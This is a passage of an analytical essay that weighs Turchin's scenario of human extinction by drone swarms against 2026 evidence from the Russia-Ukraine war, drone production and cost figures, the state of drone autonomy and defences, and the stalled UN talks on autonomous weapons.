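But a world war would affect several of these conditions at once. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of such a war, and that the conditions on price, range and willingness each have an 80 percent chance of being met if it happens and 30 percent if it doesn't. Each still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five conditions hold doubles to about 2 percent. Defence is not among the three because a war would push defenders to improve as well. These inputs are invented, and different ones could easily make the result ten times higher or lower. The chance of extinction would be smaller than the chance that all five conditions hold.

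Founders Pledge reports a 75 percent forecast on Metaculus that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Metaculus words the question as "at least 50 people", and its forecast has also stood at 80 percent. These forecasts don't contradict Turchin's much lower number. The world's population is more than 100 million times larger than 50, so forecasters can be nearly certain of a massacre and still think extinction by drones is close to impossible. They have also been too early before. Founders Pledge had cited a Metaculus forecast on whether an autonomous assassination would happen by 2025, and none did.

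### Why Turchin expects a complex catastrophe instead

Turchin considers a wider, complex catastrophe much more likely, in which several causes combine and none would be sufficient alone. If a world war broke out in the 2020s or 2030s, he would expect the two sides to use nuclear weapons, biological weapons and drones. Each threatens different people, so someone sheltered from one might be exposed to another. People who survived all three might still lose the technology they depended on, and he thinks such a collapse could slowly end in extinction.

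Drones might also help start the war. An attacker could use them anonymously or frame another country. A nuclear power that feared losing its missiles to a surprise drone attack might strike first. This is the most convincing part of Turchin's case, because it doesn't require billions of drones or an order to kill everyone.

Aguirre tried to quantify this danger. He cited estimates of a 0.5 to 20 percent chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and assumed such a war would kill one to seven billion people. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and 150 million.

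His critic thought the truth was near the bottom of those ranges, and also pointed out that robots could save soldiers' lives. Wars between or within states were killing about 87,000 people a year, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. At the low end of Aguirre's range, the benefit slightly exceeds the harm, so the argument depends heavily on how likely nuclear war already is.

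It is harder to show that a combined disaster is the more likely route to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss how failures in several areas could reinforce one another, but say they have not established that this is more likely than a single direct disaster. Their discussion of military escalation covers misread signals and rushed decisions but doesn't mention drone swarms. Part of Turchin's claim is also true almost by definition, because any large war in the 2030s would involve drones, whether or not they changed how many people died.

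Turchin gives no probability for the complex catastrophe. In their risk scale, Turchin and Denkenberger give a collapse of civilisation a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. At that rate, a collapse partly caused by drones would have to be more than 10 percent likely to threaten the species more than the 1 percent risk he assigns to drones alone. His claim that the complex catastrophe is "much more probable" is easier to accept for mass death or collapse than for extinction.

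## The record: what drones in use since 2018 show

Since February 2022, Russia and Ukraine have fought a war with attack drones on a scale nobody had tried when Turchin wrote. The war provides direct evidence on some of his conditions, such as price and defence, but much less on whether anyone would use drones to attack civilians worldwide.

### Price and output

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small drone that a pilot usually steers through its camera. It costs about $500, according to *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, a 2026 article for national security readers. That is 50 times the highest price that meets Turchin's conditions, and almost 400 times the $1.30 he expected a mass-produced drone to cost.

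Ukraine's drone output grew at least fivefold in two years, from 800,000 in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and the government plans to build 7 million in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year.

Higher Ukrainian figures refer to how many drones factories could make. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year. The technology site TechRadar reported that President Zelensky has since spoken of 10 million drones, with plans for 20 million. In another article, TechRadar said actual production in 2026 was on course to reach 5 or 6 million.

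Russian output is less certain. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (Romanenko, 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). But TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds a year, and Russia may fall well short of its plan. TechRadar also says China makes about 2 million, mostly for civilian beginners. That looks low, since the Chinese company DJI dominates a consumer market about four times that size.

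Adding the Russian and Ukrainian plans to the Chinese and American estimates gives about 16.4 million drones a year. If the four countries made that many in 2026 and then doubled their output every year, they would make about 246 million drones from 2026 through 2029. Turchin thought tens of billions might be possible in the 2020s, which is at least 40 times as many as even this generous projection.

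Turchin was closer on the speed of growth. Ukraine has roughly doubled its drone output each year, faster than the two-year doubling he took from the consumer market, though the buyers have been armies.

This growth also weakens an argument against Turchin. Maas and colleagues relied partly on Janes's forecast of 2,000 attack drones in a decade, but in 2025 Ukraine alone made about 11,000 drones a day. Even if Janes was counting only larger aircraft, a shortage of drones is no longer a good reason to doubt that a swarm could kill a million people.

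### The cost formula with 2026 numbers

About three-quarters of the drones made today never reach their targets, according to *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*. If one in four succeeds, the cost formula gives:

**8.2 billion people × $500 ÷ 0.25 = $16.4 trillion**

The 32.8 billion drones would cost $16.4 trillion, not counting delivery. That is 164 times Turchin's limit of $100 billion, and about six years of world military spending at the 2024 level, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at about $2.7 trillion. Building the drones would take 2,000 years at 16.4 million a year, or 11 years if output doubled every year.

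Each drone would have to cost about $3 for the attack to fit within $100 billion at the same success rate. On Turchin's learning curve, even a millionfold rise in production would lower the price from $500 to only about $10. Ukraine made about 7 million drones from 2023 to 2025, so a millionfold increase would mean 7 trillion drones, more than 200 times as many as the attack would need.

A drone built only to attack people could be smaller than an FPV drone, which also has to be able to damage vehicles, so it might start from a lower price. But the FPV price is for a drone with a human pilot. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* gives a price of about $500 for the add-on that lets an FPV drone finish an attack after losing its connection, which would double the drone's price. It predicts that a drone that needs no pilot will cost thousands of dollars, at least at first.

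The total cost is higher for drones with the range Turchin wanted, which was more than 1,000 kilometres. FPV drones are cheap but fly a few tens of kilometres at most. The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities, can fly far enough, but the drone news site DroneXL (2026) prices it at $20,000. One for every person alive would cost $164 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Fewer might be needed in crowded places, because a Shahed can kill several people at once.

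### How autonomous the drones are

Most FPV drones still have a pilot, who flies by radio or through a long fibre-optic cable. In newer models, the pilot picks a target and software steers the last part of the flight, a technique called terminal guidance. Many newer systems can use it to keep tracking a target when jamming cuts the radio link, as NDTV reported from an Associated Press interview with the head of Ukraine's military AI centre. These drones aren't autonomous under the standard definition, because a person chooses what they will hit.

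The best-known claim that a drone selected its own target comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that any of the drones had selected its own target or killed anyone, so the case remains disputed.

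Later reports make stronger claims. According to *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, Ukrainian forces in October 2025 intercepted a Russian V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects targets independently. Russia unveiled another such drone, the Geran-4, in 2026, according to the same article. In *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert writes that Ukraine used autonomous Hornet drones against supply routes around Mariupol that June. Alpert says they struck without human intervention, but also that someone had programmed them to lock on to targets. If the operators had already chosen particular trucks or bridges, the Hornets were more like guided missiles than slaughterbots.

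Other observers think full autonomy has yet to arrive. Euromaidan Press drew on more than a dozen interviews for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, and *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. Yet the International Committee of the Red Cross describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

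Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The Red Cross uses the broad standard definition, while Euromaidan Press requires one machine to navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. A weapon can also exist without armies using it routinely. Activists who want a ban say that drones have struck independently only in select instances so far, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They have an incentive to report any other cases they know of, so this is probably a fair description of late 2026.

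Coordination is further behind. Russia has generally launched 5,000 to 6,000 Shaheds a month, by DroneXL's count, and between a fifth and a half of those are decoys. These are mass attacks, but nothing in that account suggests that the drones coordinate as a swarm would. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, which is otherwise confident about the technology, lists getting drones to work together towards an objective among the things that make human pilots especially hard to replace. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within the next few years. Even then, each drone might find and attack targets without coordinating with the others.

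Another of Turchin's conditions was that capable narrow AI would fit inside a small drone several years before superintelligence arrived. Drones like the V2U suggest that his forecast for miniaturisation wasn't far off, although they are much bigger than the palm-sized machine in the film. He did not foresee how quickly general-purpose AI would improve. General-purpose models now write large programs and do original mathematics, while nobody is known to be mass-producing cheap autonomous microdrones. Superintelligence hasn't arrived, so his condition could still be met, but a gap of several years looks less likely than it did in 2018.

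### Whether drones get through

Armies stop drones by jamming their signals, hanging nets over roads, and shooting or ramming them. The early response to Shaheds seemed to support Turchin's view that defence costs far more than attack. DroneXL points out that Ukraine could not keep firing $1 million Patriot missiles at $20,000 drones.

Then Ukraine developed interceptor drones that cost as little as $2,500, an eighth of the price of a Shahed. Even if stopping one Shahed took four interceptors, Ukraine would spend less than Russia. According to Petrov's *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*, the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has since reported that Ukraine is intercepting a larger share of Russia's one-way attack drones. DroneXL warns that the interceptors might still not be enough if Russia launched 1,000 drones a day, about five times the usual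 rate.

A $2,500 interceptor costs five times as much as the FPV drone it targets, which favours the attacker, and small drones are harder to see coming. Jamming has been the most important defence against them, but it is becoming less effective. Fibre-optic drones and drones that make their own decisions have no radio link to jam, although jamming can still make an autonomous drone lose its way if it relies on satellite navigation. Defending against small drones also takes a lot of people. Romanenko reported Syrskyi as saying that Russia was deploying four more regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries against Ukrainian strike drones.

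Defence seems to be improving against large, long-range drones and worsening against small, short-range ones. Turchin's claim that defenders face a lasting disadvantage holds for small drones but looks wrong for large ones. His scenario needs drones with the range of the large ones and the low price of the small ones, so neither trend is enough to show whether defenders could stop them.

The one-in-four success rate is also a poor guide to a worldwide attack. More drones might get through to an unprepared town than to soldiers near the front, who expect drones and have nets and jammers. But pilots at the front launch from nearby and know roughly where the enemy is. The war in Ukraine gives no success rate for remote farms and islands, because nobody there has tried to find every person on a continent. Even at the front, fewer than one in four drones must succeed in the formula's sense, because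 a drone that reaches its target may only wreck a truck or wound a soldier.

### The 2026 debate about drones as weapons of mass destruction

*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* argues that the war in Ukraine doesn't show that slaughterbots are still some way off. The two armies there have every reason to replace their drone pilots but haven't managed it, because a drone on a battlefield must tell camouflaged friends from enemies, avoid decoys and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. An attacker who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately could ignore nearly all of that. The article concludes that the technology for such an attack on a city is ready or very nearly ready, and that ethics and other military priorities are holding it back more than engineering is.

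The argument about targeting is sound and makes the battlefield record less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rest is easy. A drone would still have to find its way around an unfamiliar city, and many thousands would have to work the first time anyone used them together. Several commenters on the article made this point. One wrote that the engineering was very hard and would need repeated testing, while terrorist groups have few skilled engineers, attract attention from intelligence services and struggle to keep large projects secret. The author thought the software problem was solvable, and expected smugglers and friendly governments to pass such drones on once a few major militaries mass-produced them.

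One commenter doubted that people who want to kill civilians at random would choose $500 drones, since they have cheaper options, and thought assassination a more likely use. Another pointed out that many attackers who use simpler methods get caught or killed, whereas someone operating drones from a distance might escape and attack again. A commenter also argued that most countries already control what crosses their borders reasonably well and would tighten those controls if the threat became serious. The author had less faith in local protection, because cities are open and crowded and someone has to install the defences before an attack.

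A different objection was that the article had picked the wrong users. Drones have been bad at conquering territory but very good at defending it, so a weak state might stockpile them to threaten retaliation against a stronger one. This seems more plausible than the terrorist version, and the article says that autonomous drones would help rogue states more than superpowers. Such a state would have a standing robotic army large enough to threaten a rival's cities. Another reader worried that hackers might turn stored drones on their owners, which is close to one of Turchin's scenarios. However, a stockpile built to threaten a few cities would be far too small to threaten all of humanity.

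Turchin also joined the discussion, saying that he had researched the same topic eight years earlier, that the article reached mostly the same conclusions, and that it might be interesting to compare what had changed since. In both works, small drones could become cheap, hard to stop and dangerous to civilians. But the article is about besieging a city, not about whether drones could kill everyone. It also predicts that the countries with the best AI will build autonomous drones first, whereas Turchin's scenario depends on the most advanced AI arriving late. His scenario also requires the great powers to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon, but according to the article they would gain little from doing so.

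The 2026 exchange partly repeats one from 2020, when the critic commented on Aguirre's post that three years had passed since the film and nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested they were "not so easy or useful". Aguirre replied that the film was meant to be speculative, and pointed to the Kargu as evidence that autonomous weapons were both easy and useful. The critic is still right about the exact drone in the film. But the critic's argument was partly that a useful weapon would already have appeared, and autonomy has since proved useful enough for two armies to race to develop it.

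### Willingness and the UN talks

Ukraine's former commander Valerii Zaluzhnyi has said the country must win the race for autonomy by 2027, according to Euromaidan Press, which adds that the United States and China are spending billions on the same goal. Ukraine wants autonomous drones to use against an enemy army because it is short of soldiers and needs machines that keep working when jammed. This shows that governments will pay for very large numbers of drones in a war, which supports the first half of Turchin's condition about willingness, but it is little evidence for the second half, that someone would turn them on large civilian populations.

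Diplomats have not put binding limits on any of this. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set a 2026 deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. On 21 November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. They gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

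The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward. ABC News reported that Max Tegmark, one of those who replied to Scharre in 2018, complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

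American and Russian opposition makes a binding agreement unlikely before 2029. Both governments are developing these weapons and don't want restrictions on them, though this doesn't mean that either plans to use swarms against civilians. Their consent would matter a great deal in a world war, and they are among the countries least willing to give it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also not cover most of the drones now in production, because people still pilot them, although new software could later make some of them autonomous.
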